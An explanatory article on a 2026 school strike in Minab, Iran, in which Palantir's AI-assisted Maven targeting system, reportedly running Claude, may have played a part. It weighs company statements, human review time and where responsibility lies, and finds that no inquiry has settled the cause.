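In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help select targets, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

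Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, 2026).

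Both companies' statements could be true without establishing the cause. Software can work as designed and pass on an outdated record, and a human can make the final decision without any realistic chance of noticing the error. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each target, because many teams can work at once and may have prepared targets long before the war.

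No published inquiry has settled whether AI chose the school as a target or influenced that choice, what the people who approved the strike saw, how long they had, or who received the reported warnings. If the people who approved the strike had recent images and enough time to study them, much of the responsibility would be theirs. If they had only an outdated record and no practical way to check it, more of the responsibility would belong to the commanders who set the pace and the people who maintained the data.
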